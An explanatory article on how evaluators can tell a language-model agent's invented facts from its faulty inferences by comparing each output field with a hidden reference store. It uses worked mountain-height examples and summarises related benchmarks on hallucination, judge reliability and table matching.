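# Telling invented facts from wrong inferences in language-model agents by checking each output field against a hidden reference store

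## What are invented facts and wrong inferences, and why check them against a hidden reference?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a very large body of writing enables it to produce many facts that aren't in its input. These facts make up its parametric knowledge, named after the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a goal, picks an action such as a web search or a calculation, takes in the result, and picks again until the job is done. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a decision process in which the agent never observes the full state of its environment and acts on a belief about that state, which it updates at every turn.

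Agents often deliver structured outputs, which have a fixed format, such as a price table, a travel plan or a customer record. Each value in a structured output is called a field, or a cell if the output is a table. A fact field holds something the agent has to know or look up, such as a mountain's height. A derived field follows from other fields by a stated rule, such as a sum, a ranking or the choice of the cheapest option.

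Suppose someone asks for a table of the two highest mountains, their heights and the difference in height. Everest is 8,849 metres and K2 is 8,611, so the difference is 238. One agent writes 8,511 for K2 and 338 for the difference. Its subtraction is correct, but the height is false. If the model produced that height from memory and stated it as true, the error is a parametric hallucination. Another agent writes both heights correctly but still gives 338 for the difference. This is a reasoning failure, a conclusion that does not follow from the facts the agent stated or received.

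A grader who looks only at the difference sees the same wrong number twice. Marking each whole table right or wrong doesn't separate the two cases either, because both tables fail. An agent that made both mountains 100 metres too low would still get the correct difference of 238 and pass if only the difference were graded. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing every field with a list of true values that the agent cannot read, then checking whether each wrong derived field was based on right or wrong facts. The method has no standard name and no founding paper. Its parts come from benchmarks for table-building agents, travel planning and recall from memory, and from research on diagnosing errors.

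### Why the cause matters

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes a calculation that uses a retrieved value. The repair starts with the value's source if the value lacks support, and with the inference if the value is right but the arithmetic is wrong. Accuracy on the final answer isn't enough to tell which repair is needed. The survey also cites work on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. Models invented links and then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph. Training such a model on the rules of colouring would not address the invented links.

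An overall error rate can hide large differences between kinds of question. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small simulated worlds in which the simulator records every fact. In the gridworlds (rooms with doors, objects, fire and floods), Kimi K2.6 gave false answers to 9.3% of questions overall. The rate was 5.4% when the model only had to read off something in view and 47.4% when it had to work out what an action would cause. GPT-5.5 had an overall rate of 5.0%, with 0.4% and 25.3% on the same two kinds of question. These worlds show the model the facts it needs, so they test reading, tracking and inference rather than recall from training, but an average can hide such differences in other tests too.

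The two errors also have different causes, as two examples from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model can't work out a birthday by reasoning, because nothing else about a person implies it. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from this: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished its first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Counting the Ds requires no new fact. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer,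 1.

The two kinds of error therefore need different remedies. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) pairs knowledge errors with retrieval, which fetches documents and gives them to the model. It pairs logic errors with methods that make the model work in explicit steps or hand the work to a tool such as a calculator. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrieval helps most where the truth consists of separate facts in external documents, and does little where the answer has to be inferred. Even with perfect retrieval, a model can misread the documents.

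A model that lacks a fact can also leave the field blank. Ordinary scoring discourages this. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p then scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Leaving K2's height blank makes sense if the model has no good source for it, but there is much less reason to leave the difference blank once both heights are in the table. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish fact fields from derived ones to judge whether a blank is prudent or unfinished work.

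### What the agent must not see

A hidden reference store is a structured database of facts that the evaluator uses and the agent cannot read. For the mountain example, a two-row list is enough. Larger tasks might use a knowledge base, a frozen copy of an encyclopedia or the internal state of a simulator.

The theory comes from a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, which separates a reference world, which fixes what is true for the task, from a view function, which fixes how much of that world the model may see. A conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree, and a truth function then labels each claim true, false or unknown. In one of their examples, a model is given no documents and asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami, but the official record lists Jon Fosse. The evaluator can still label the claim false because the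 reference world exists even when the model's view is empty. A hidden store is a reference world that the evaluator has kept out of the agent's view.

The reference store has to stay hidden because an agent that could open it would copy 8,611 from it. The match would then show only that the agent can find a row and transcribe a number, not what the model states from its own knowledge or how well the agent finds facts elsewhere. If the store also held the difference, the agent could copy that too, and the answer would no longer test its reasoning. The agent may still search the web freely, as long as it cannot open the evaluator's store.

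A mismatch shows that the agent's value or the store is wrong, but it does not by itself show that the agent's value came from the model's memory. The agent may have read 8,511 on an inaccurate web page, or changed a digit when copying 8,611 from a search result. It may also have found no height and estimated one from other information. A closed-book test, in which the model answers without search, tools or supplied documents, rules out the web page and the copying error but not the estimate.

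Even in closed-book conditions, the reference store may be wrong or incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which tests short factual answers without retrieval, warns that a mismatch establishes neither a hallucination nor its cause, because a valid answer may be missing from the reference's list of accepted forms. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), human annotators checked the facts in answers that an existing benchmark had marked incorrect against its reference answers, and often judged them correct.

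Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that a fact may be absent from training or stored in the model but out of reach, and that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses it. An evaluator can only observe whether some wording of the question brings out the right answer. Comparing an output with the reference store is therefore the first step in a diagnosis, and further tests are needed to find the cause.

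### What "hallucination" means

Researchers don't reliably use "hallucination" to mean an invented fact. Kim and colleagues audited papers on text models that had the word in their titles, drawn from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. Nineteen said the most important distinction was whether the model lacks the fact or has it and uses it wrongly.

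Surveys classify hallucinations in at least two ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a common split between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied text. Li and colleagues instead separate knowledge-based from logic-based hallucinations, which is close to the division between invented facts and wrong inferences, though they acknowledge that it does not cover every cause. The categories in one split do not match those in the other. For example, an agent that misreports a figure from a document has been unfaithful to its source, but it may have reasoned correctly from the misreported figure.

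Definitions of hallucination disagree most about bad reasoning. Lin and colleagues count a plausible but logically flawed plan as a "reasoning hallucination". The 2025 definition by Liu and colleagues excludes planning errors, in which the agent represents the world correctly but picks a poor action. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, is narrower still. It uses the word only for unsupported facts about the real world and classes every other wrong output as an error. Under the scheme of Li and colleagues, an agent that has two correct heights but wrongly gives their difference as 338 metres has produced a logic-based hallucination. It has also hallucinated under the 2025 definition, because 338 is a false claim about the world, however the agent arrived at it. That definition therefore counts a wrong inference as a hallucination when it produces a false claim, but not when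 it only produces a poor action.

Replacing "hallucination" with another word has not helped much. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that persists under every rewording of the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports nearly the opposite usage, in which the word means random but plausible inventions, as distinct from persistent falsehoods. "Parametric hallucination" and "reasoning failure" are therefore safer terms than "hallucination" alone. Yu and colleagues similarly record unsupported premises and invalid inferences separately, with "unknown" as a third possible answer for each.

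### Why not ask another model?

Building a store costs effort, and it is tempting to have a second language model read the table and judge it. Without a reference, though, the judge has to get the answer from somewhere. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model such a judge as a solver in disguise. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and the judge would itself reach the right one with probability c, with its errors spread evenly over the others. It approves an answer when that answer agrees with its own. It then approves a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half, comes to

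½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

This exceeds one half, the level of chance, only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge must be able to answer before it can grade.

Their measurements fit the formula. On five-option research mathematics questions, a Claude Sonnet judge could solve 26.7% of the problems itself, against 20% by chance. The formula allows a score of at most 0.542, and the judge scored 0.489. On factual questions with free-text answers, it could solve 56.7% and scored 0.735 against a ceiling of 0.783, which is usable but far from reliable. The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that the judge and agent err independently. Models with similar training data may share mistakes, which is most worrying for invented facts. A judge that has learned the same false height for K2 as the agent would approve it.

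Other work also finds reference-free judges inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. Giving the judge a reference helps, but only partly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges then tended to disregard the reference in favour of their parametric knowledge. This is a strong reason to have a program compare the answers wherever the fields allow it, as Liu and colleagues do in the terminal tasks of *HalluWorld*, where models answer in a fixed format and rules score the result.

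The case against the judge is weaker for derived fields. Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions without an easy local check, and anyone can check a subtraction by redoing it from the heights in the table. A stated height can't be recomputed this way, so the store is hardest to replace for fact fields.

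## How does a field-by-field check tell the two apart?

No published benchmark appears to check table cells against a hidden store to tell invented facts from wrong inferences. The closest is *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), which generates questions that require both looking up a value and doing a calculation.

### The closest benchmark

Lee and colleagues compute each answer before writing its question. A program picks an entity such as Mount Fuji from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and runs a formula on one or more of its numerical properties. For Mount Fuji, the formula converts elevation into atmospheric pressure. A language model then writes a question that describes the mountain through clues without naming it, so anyone answering has to identify the mountain, find its elevation and do the calculation. The reference answer comes entirely from code and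 stored data.

Six models each attempted 268 questions three times. An answer within 2% of the reference counted as right, except in history, where it had to be exact. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, identified the entity 86% of the time but gave the right answer only 20% of the time. The published settings list no tools, and Lee and colleagues say the wrong property values came from the models' parametric memory.

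Lee and colleagues grouped the models' wrong answers by whether the entity was right and how far off the number was. For answers that were 2–50% off, they read the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. Wrong property values made up 39–64% of each model's failures. Confirmed calculation errors made up 15% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Llama 4 Maverick, but less than 3% for each of the other four models. In another 3–32% of failures, they could not tell from the trace whether the value or the formula was wrong.

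Those unresolved cases arise because the answer format has one line for the entity and one for the final number, but none for the elevation. A program therefore can't compare the elevation with the database, and the trace may not mention it clearly. The analysis also seems to count a calculation error only where the model used correct values. A model that starts from a wrong elevation and then misapplies the formula is presumably counted as having a wrong value, so the small share of calculation errors may understate how often models miscalculate. Both problems shrink if the agent has to write the elevation in a separate field and the evaluator recalculates the final number from whatever the agent wrote.

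### The procedure

Take a store with three rows: Denali at 6,190 metres, Kilimanjaro at 5,895 and Elbrus at 5,642. The task asks for the three heights and the gap between the highest and lowest mountain, which is 548 metres. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the schema, which is the list of fields and the format of each. Here it has three heights and one gap, all in whole metres. Every value that a derived field depends on should have a field of its own.
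2. Mark each field as fact or derived, and write down the rule for each derived field. The heights are fact fields. The gap is a derived field, and its rule is the largest height minus the smallest.
3. Look up each fact field in the store and record a verdict: match, contradiction, not covered by the store, or left blank.
4. Recompute each derived field twice, once from the store's values and once from the values that the agent stated.
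5. Compare the agent's derived value with both results.

The evaluator should settle the schema and the rules before seeing any output, because afterwards it is too easy to find a rule that makes a wrong answer look reasonable. The evaluator must also keep "not covered" separate from "contradiction". *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a system for checking reasoning steps against web evidence, flags a step as a factual error if sources conflict or if it finds none, and leaves the user to review the flags. That catches more errors, but it can also flag true statements for which the system finds no source.

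Listing the inputs of a derived field takes some care. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, address the same problem in worked maths solutions. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, all of which are needed. By that definition, all three heights are premises of the gap. The subtraction uses only two numbers, but the evaluator needs Kilimanjaro's height to confirm that Elbrus is the lowest. If the schema also asked for the names of the highest and lowest mountains, the evaluator could tell an error in choosing the mountains from an error in subtracting.

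In a free-form solution, the checker has to find the premises first. When Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o do this, it found 94% of the premises in a set of school maths problems, but 14% of the steps it named were not premises. On harder competition problems, it found 90% of the premises, and 31% of the steps it named were not premises. A schema avoids this source of error by listing the inputs in advance, provided the agent follows the schema's rule.

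### The sorting rule

Let x be the heights the agent stated, x* the heights in the store, f the rule, and y the gap the agent stated. The gap is true if y = f(x*), and it follows from the agent's own heights if y = f(x).

If every height the agent reports matches the store, x and x* are the same, so the recomputed gaps f(x) and f(x*) are equal. The agent's gap, y, is then right if it matches that value and a reasoning failure if it doesn't. If a height is false, f(x) and f(x*) usually differ, and y can equal one of them or neither. In the table below, the agent always reports the correct heights for Denali and Kilimanjaro.

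| Elbrus, as stated | Gap, as stated | Gap from the store | Gap from the agent's heights | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,642 | 548 | 548 | 548 | No error |
| 5,462 | 728 | 548 | 728 | False fact, then a valid inference |
| 5,642 | 448 | 548 | 548 | Reasoning failure |
| 5,462 | 748 | 548 | 728 | False fact and reasoning failure |
| 5,462 | 548 | 548 | 728 | True answer that does not follow from the stated heights |

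You can't tell what caused an error from its size. A gap of 728 is 33% too large and one of 448 is 18% too small, so both fall in the range where Lee and colleagues had to read the traces.

An agent that writes 5,462 for Elbrus and 548 for the gap is the hardest to diagnose. It may have remembered the gap as a fact, or used the correct 5,642 in its working and swapped two digits when it filled in the table, or made a second mistake that cancelled the first. Strictly, this is a reasoning failure, because 548 does not follow from the stated heights. But two of the three explanations involve no bad arithmetic, so it is better to record the case separately. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong intermediate entity but still gave the right final answer,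 while GPT-5 got both wrong.

A false height can also leave the gap unchanged. Suppose the agent writes 5,985 for Kilimanjaro and gets the other two heights right. Kilimanjaro's height is still between the other two, so f(x) and f(x*) are both 548. If the agent gives 548, its answer is true and its inference is valid, and the only error is in the field for Kilimanjaro's height.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well models grade students' maths, reports a similar accident. A student's incorrect function happened to have the same minimum on the relevant interval, −1/2, as the correct one. Gemini noticed the error but awarded 11 points out of 14, partly because it judged the later steps to be sound. The study describes this score as too generous. An examiner can reasonably withhold such points because the student did not solve the problem that was set, but someone looking for the cause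 of an error still needs to record whether the later steps were valid.

A match between y and f(x) is stronger evidence for some fields than for others. The agent could have written hundreds of plausible gaps, so if it writes exactly the 728 that its own heights imply, coincidence is unlikely. But if the field is for the name of the lowest mountain, an agent that picks one of the three at random will agree with its own heights a third of the time. Even an exact 728 shows only that the gap is consistent with the heights, not that the agent subtracted one from the other. Yu and colleagues point out that a dependency visible in the text may not reflect the hidden computation, and that to establish that it does, someone has to change a premise and see whether the answer changes.

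The second recomputation doesn't need the store, so it still works if the store has no height for Kilimanjaro.

The check also helps interpret blank fields. If the agent states all three heights but leaves the gap blank, it hasn't finished the task. *StressEval* (2026), which turns models' failures on table questions into patterns for new test items, classifies an answer of "unknown" as a reasoning error if the table contains what the model needed. If the agent has also left Elbrus's height blank, the gap can't be calculated from its table, so it is reasonable to leave the gap blank too.

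### How one false fact spreads

Suppose the schema also asks for the mean height and the name of the lowest mountain. The true mean is 5,909 metres. An agent that writes 5,462 for Elbrus but does everything else correctly will get a mean of 5,849 and a gap of 728, and will still name Elbrus as the lowest. Three of its six fields are wrong because of one false fact. A larger error can also change which mountain the agent names. If it instead writes 5,495 for Kilimanjaro, it should conclude that Kilimanjaro is the lowest and that the gap is 695. Both conclusions are false, but they follow from the heights it stated.

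Counting every wrong field as a separate error therefore exaggerates how badly this agent reasons. Automatic graders of mathematical proofs can make a similar mistake. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that penalised one conceptual error twice. It took off several partial-credit points for the error and then deducted more for the same error as a major one, which could reduce a solution with substantial progress to 0 out of 7.

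Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step with a false premise an accumulation error, and a mistake in the step itself a native error. Their method asks a language model to check each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against its premises alone. A program then follows the links between steps to find valid ones that rest on faulty ones. This identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than showing the model the whole solution so far. However, the method uses no reference answers, so it can't show whether a false premise changed the result. If an agent writes 5,985 for Kilimanjaro and correctly derives a gap of 548, the gap would count as an accumulation error even though it is true. Recomputing the gap from the store shows that the false height made no difference to it.

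Yu and colleagues record the reuse of an error separately from its origin because both may need repair. In one of their cases, a model gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. It gets three more remainders wrong and then uses them in later multiplications. Correcting only the final answer would leave all of that faulty working in place. Similarly, if an editor corrects the gap in the mountain table from 728 to 548 but leaves Elbrus at 5,462, the gap is right but no longer follows from the heights.

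The more inputs a derived field has, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If an agent gets each height right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, it gets all three heights right with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. For ten mountains, the probability is about 0.35. Unless errors cancel, an agent with perfect arithmetic would then give a wrong mean for about two out of three ten-mountain tables. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as questions needed more inputs. Average accuracy across their six models was 18.8% on questions that needed one property of one entity, 11.1% on those that needed two properties, and 7.4% on those that needed at least two entities and two properties. Questions with more inputs may also involve harder identification and harder calculations, so false values may not explain the whole decline.

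*Thinking to Recall* (2026) provides more direct evidence from reasoning traces. The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question, extracted the facts the model recalled in each, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every fact using web search. Among traces for the same question, those that contained a false fact led to a correct answer less often than those in which every fact was right. The researchers did not insert the false facts, and Yu and colleagues caution that other properties of a trace, such as the model's confidence, could explain this kind of difference in accuracy. A recomputed field gives more specific evidence, because a gap of 728 is exactly what the false height implies.

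How often an error occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. In tests of scientific agents, *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) found that the agents' most common error was retrieving the right evidence but failing to connect it to the answer. These errors were comparatively easy to repair. Severity depended more on the type of error and where it occurred in the chain of reasoning.

### What breaks the rule

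The sorting rule works only if the output contains every input to the derived field. If an agent gives a gap of 728 metres and no heights, the evaluator can't tell whether it took Elbrus to be 5,462 metres high or Denali to be 6,370, because either error would produce that gap. Guessing a height to fit the answer would make the diagnosis circular. *TopBench* (2026), which tests models on predictive questions about tables, has a safeguard against this kind of guess. A judge model extracts values from an answer, and a further check discards any value that the answer did not explicitly state.

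The evaluator could fix this by requiring the heights, but that may change what is being measured. *Thinking to Recall* found that recalling related facts during reasoning can help a model reach a correct answer. An agent that must write out three heights may therefore get the gap right more often than one asked only for the gap.

A valid derivation that the evaluator did not anticipate can look like a reasoning failure. Suppose the agent states all three heights correctly and gives a gap of 549 metres. It could have subtracted Elbrus's height in feet (18,510) from Denali's (20,310) and converted the difference of 1,800 feet to 548.6 metres, which rounds to 549. A tolerance of one metre would accept this answer, but valid derivations of other fields differ by more. Population density, one of the calculations in DRBENCHER, is population divided by area, but encyclopedias also print it as a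 fact. An agent that copies a printed density may contradict its own population and area figures because they come from a different year.

If several derivations are acceptable, the evaluator can recompute the field by each one and record a reasoning failure only if the agent's value matches none of the results. Each added derivation makes an accidental match with a wrong value more likely, so the list should be short and fixed in advance. Leaving the decision to a judge model is also risky. In another case from *RealMath-Eval*, a model mistook a fragment of a derivation for a complete alternative method and gave roughly full credit for that part of the problem, although the experts' rubric required explicit intermediate results.

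Decisions about which rows to include are even harder to check, because they mix fact and inference. Suppose the agent has to choose the mountains above 5,500 metres. It lists Denali and Kilimanjaro, with correct heights and a gap of 295. Every value it wrote is true or follows from the others, but Elbrus is missing. The agent may have believed that Elbrus is 5,462 metres high and correctly excluded it on that basis, had the right height but misapplied the threshold, or never thought of Elbrus at all. Because the missing row gives no height, the evaluator can't recompute the decision to exclude it.

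The schema can expose some of this by requiring every candidate, including rejected ones, with its height and a yes-or-no field for inclusion. Inclusion can then be checked like any other derived field. But an evaluator who supplies the candidates gives away part of the answer, and if the agent has to name them, the check still can't show why a mountain is missing from the list.

Bad row selection can also look like invention. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling failures in agents, describes an agent that was asked to list Argentine films but returned documentaries and sports clips because its database query lacked a condition on the type of item. *SHIELDA* files the case under "hallucinated facts", although the data were valid and the paper acknowledges that the agent misused structured knowledge and did not invent information. A log of the agent's queries would show which error occurred,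 but the finished list alone would not.

The boundary between fact and inference is partly a convention. *HalluClear* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, puts fabricated facts under "reasoning hallucination", along with faulty logic, and notes that its categories often occur together. An evaluator who marks each field as fact or inference in advance must also choose a boundary, but readers of the results can see where it is.

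### Methods that split reasoning into premises and conclusions

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) applies similar logic to reasoning written as prose. The study tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers treated each sentence in 50 reasoning chains from five open models as a step and judged its premise and conclusion separately.

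A step is sound if its premise is correct and a correct conclusion validly follows. It is a "deductive failure" if the premise is correct but flawed reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion. If the premise is wrong, the step is a "compounded failure" when the conclusion is also wrong and "fortuitous correctness" when the conclusion is right. A sentence that only restates a clue or an earlier finding counts as a declarative statement. Across the five models, about 46–51% of steps were sound, roughly 25–35% were deductive or compounded failures, and less than 6% were fortuitous correctness.

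The table below applies the published definitions of three schemes to the mountain example. For Mukherjee and colleagues, the label describes the gap alone.

| Elbrus and gap, as stated | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Mukherjee and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,462 and 728 | Compounded failure | Accumulation error | Unsupported premise, reused |
| 5,642 and 448 | Deductive failure | Native error | Invalid inference |
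| 5,462 and 748 | Compounded failure | Native error | Unsupported premise and invalid inference, reuse unknown |
| 5,462 and 548 | Fortuitous correctness | Native error | Unsupported premise and invalid inference, reuse unknown |

"Compounded failure" covers both a gap of 728, which follows from the false height, and a gap of 748, which doesn't. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' finer label, "consequential error", would separate the two because it describes a conclusion that is wrong as a direct result of its premise. "Fortuitous correctness" covers both a true gap that follows from the stated heights, as with the harmless error in Kilimanjaro's height, and a true gap that contradicts them. Mukherjee and colleagues' scheme detects the invalid subtraction in the last row but can't show that 548 is true. The field check separates all these cases because it tests truth and validity independently.

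On the other hand, schemes that look at the reasoning can record things that a finished table doesn't reveal. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes misinterpreted premises from those containing a factual hallucination, while a mismatch with the store can't show which of the two occurred. The puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, however, supply their own facts, so a false premise is usually a misread clue, an unwarranted assumption or an earlier mistake, and the test reveals little about what models remember of the world.

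Labelling prose also takes a lot of judgement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues automated their check with GPT-4o, and the automated labels matched the human ones 71% of the time. Yu and colleagues had two annotators independently label 48 reasoning traces containing 334 steps. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for reuse of an earlier error. They put the first error in the same place in 41 of the 48 traces.

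Those annotators both worked with the same steps. Yu and colleagues explain that the result can depend on how someone divides the trace. Merging a correct operation with a faulty one makes the error's location less precise, and treating every neighbouring step as dependent can make an isolated error look as if it had spread. A schema fixes the units and their inputs before the agent starts, so two evaluators with the same schema and store should reach the same result. However, the check misses mistakes that never reach a field. Where a trace omits a premise or contains several derivations of the same claim, Yu and colleagues record reuse as "unknown" if the remaining evidence can't decide it. An evaluator should do the same with a table that lacks an input.

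Some benchmarks for agents label steps or whole runs in a similar way. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on office software tasks, gives a judge model a rubric that separates invented information from failures of logic and from unchecked guesses. *AgentHallu* (2026) contains 693 agent runs and tests whether a model can find the step that caused the first divergence. It treats retrieval and reasoning as separate categories. These labels help locate a faulty step, but they don't require an evaluator to compare each value in the finished output with a database.

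In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to build a database of facts from documents and then answer questions by looking facts up in it, so the database is not hidden from the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash separately grades whether the retrieved entries support each answer and whether the reasoning is correct. On 1,000 questions, training the two skills together raised the share of fully supported answers from 48% to 55% and the share with correct reasoning from 45% to 55%.

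However, the two grades overlap. The judge must record a major reasoning error whenever the model gives no answer, so a model that stops because the database lacks a necessary fact loses marks for reasoning. A field check would accept a blank gap field if a height was missing. A supported answer may also be false, because the model built the database and may have copied a fact into it incorrectly.

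## How are rows matched, values compared and scores computed?

To check the height an agent gives for Denali, a program must first find Denali in the store. It then has to decide whether the agent's value and the stored value mean the same thing, even if they look different, and combine hundreds of these results into a score. A mistake at any of these stages can make a true value look invented or a false one look correct.

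*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that several later benchmarks follow. Its 200 tasks ask an agent to search the web and fill in a table with given columns. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The reference table for that task has 533 rows.

### Matching rows to entities

Every reference table has a key, the column or combination of columns that identifies a row. The scoring program matches each of the agent's rows to the reference row with the same key. A row that exists only in the agent's table is extra, and one that exists only in the reference is missing.

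One entity can have several names, as Denali is also called Mount McKinley. If the store lists only "Denali", an agent that writes "Mount McKinley" and 6,190 metres is marked as having one extra row and one missing row, although both of its values are true. The store can list such aliases in advance. Wong and colleagues instead have a language model pair differently worded names before the program joins the tables. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, uses GPT-5.6 Luna both to pair names on the WideSearch tasks and to judge cells that need interpretation. If that model confuses two entities, the error can affect both stages.

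Two entities can also share a name. Suppose the store has a row for the Mount Olympus in Washington State, which lists its country as the United States, its height as 2,432 metres and its first ascent as 1907. An agent that means the Greek mountain writes Greece, 2,917 metres and 1913. All three values are correct for that mountain, but a program that matches on the name alone records three contradictions, and the whole row looks invented. Adding the country to the key keeps the two mountains apart, but the agent then has to get the country right before the program can check anything else in the row.

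If an agent gets the key wrong, the program can attribute the error to other fields. In the concert task the key is the date, and the reference has Taylor Swift in Brisbane on 4 February 2010 and in Sydney on 6 February. If an agent lists the Brisbane concert under 6 February, its only error is the date. But the program matches that row with the Sydney concert, marks the date as correct, and records two contradictions, one in the city and one in the venue.

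When most of a row contradicts the store, an evaluator should check the match before attributing the errors to the agent's memory, for example by looking for another stored row that fits the values. Here Brisbane and its venue fit the row for 4 February, which suggests that the date is wrong.

In *TabXEval*, Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that matching should be a separate stage. They made five altered versions of each of 50 tables, with changes such as missing rows, swapped values and converted units. People and models then filled in the same form, which counts missing, extra and partly matching content. When a system aligned the tables before comparing cells, its cell-level entries had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ones, compared with 0.41 for a model that used the same form but aligned and compared in a single step. The two-stage system agreed less closely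 with experts when ranking tables by overall quality, with a rank correlation of 0.44, but the next-best method reached only 0.30.

### Comparing two values

Once the rows match, the program compares each pair of cells by a rule that suits the column.

| Type of field | Rule | Counts as the same | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Compare at the coarser of the two granularities | 1953 and 29 May 1953 | A bare year passes where the task asked for the day |
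| Number | Remove separators, convert units and allow a tolerance | 12,742 km and 12742 | A wide tolerance accepts false values |
| Name | Ignore case and spacing, and accept known variants | Mount McKinley and Denali | A rule that accepts partial matches takes Guinea for Equatorial Guinea |
| Link | Ignore differences in form that lead to the same page | The same address with and without a final slash | Too much trimming merges different pages |
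| Free text | Have a model judge whether the meaning is the same | "Gangwon Chuncheon" and "Chuncheon, Korea" | The judge may rely on its own beliefs about the answer |

Changing the tolerance alone can change the verdict. The agent that wrote 8,511 metres for K2 instead of 8,611 was 1.16% too low. The program records a contradiction if the tolerance is 1%, but a match if it is 2%, the tolerance Lee and colleagues used for most final answers in DRBENCHER.

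The wider tolerance also distorts the diagnosis of fields that depend on the height. The same agent gives the difference between Everest and K2 as 338 metres instead of 238, which is 42% too large and outside any sensible tolerance. An evaluator who sees both heights accepted and the difference wrong will conclude that the agent can't subtract, unless they also recompute the difference from the agent's own heights. Each column needs its own tolerance, roughly as large as the disagreement between good sources. A percentage tolerance makes no sense for years, because 2% of 1953 is 39 years.

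Formatting differences can distort results as much as a bad tolerance. Jeong (2026) built the 228 Korean tables in *Ko-WideSearch* with an automated process. An agent collected the values, a separate pass looked them up again, and the process dropped any column in which the two disagreed. A simple comparator treated "12,742 km" and "12742" as different values, and also failed to match a presidential term written as 1948–1960 with the same term written as full dates. As a result, the process dropped reliable columns, and the same comparator would have marked agents' correct answers wrong.

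Jeong replaced it with a single comparator for both construction and grading, which keeps the two consistent. The comparator handles dates, separators, units and name variants. If one of its rules is too lenient, however, columns whose sources disagree are kept and wrong answers in them are accepted. The published description mentions stripping units from numbers but not converting them. A rule that only strips units would accept 12,742 miles for the Earth's diameter, which is 12,742 kilometres. Pancholi and colleagues avoid this by converting units before they measure the difference.

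Free text usually needs a model judge. Wong and colleagues compared their scoring with human experts on 200 tables from commercial systems and found agreement of 97.8% to 98.3% across four judge models. That is high for a single cell, but their English reference tables average about 940 cells. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, a table of that size has about 19 wrong verdicts, and a single wrong verdict is enough to make a perfect table fail.

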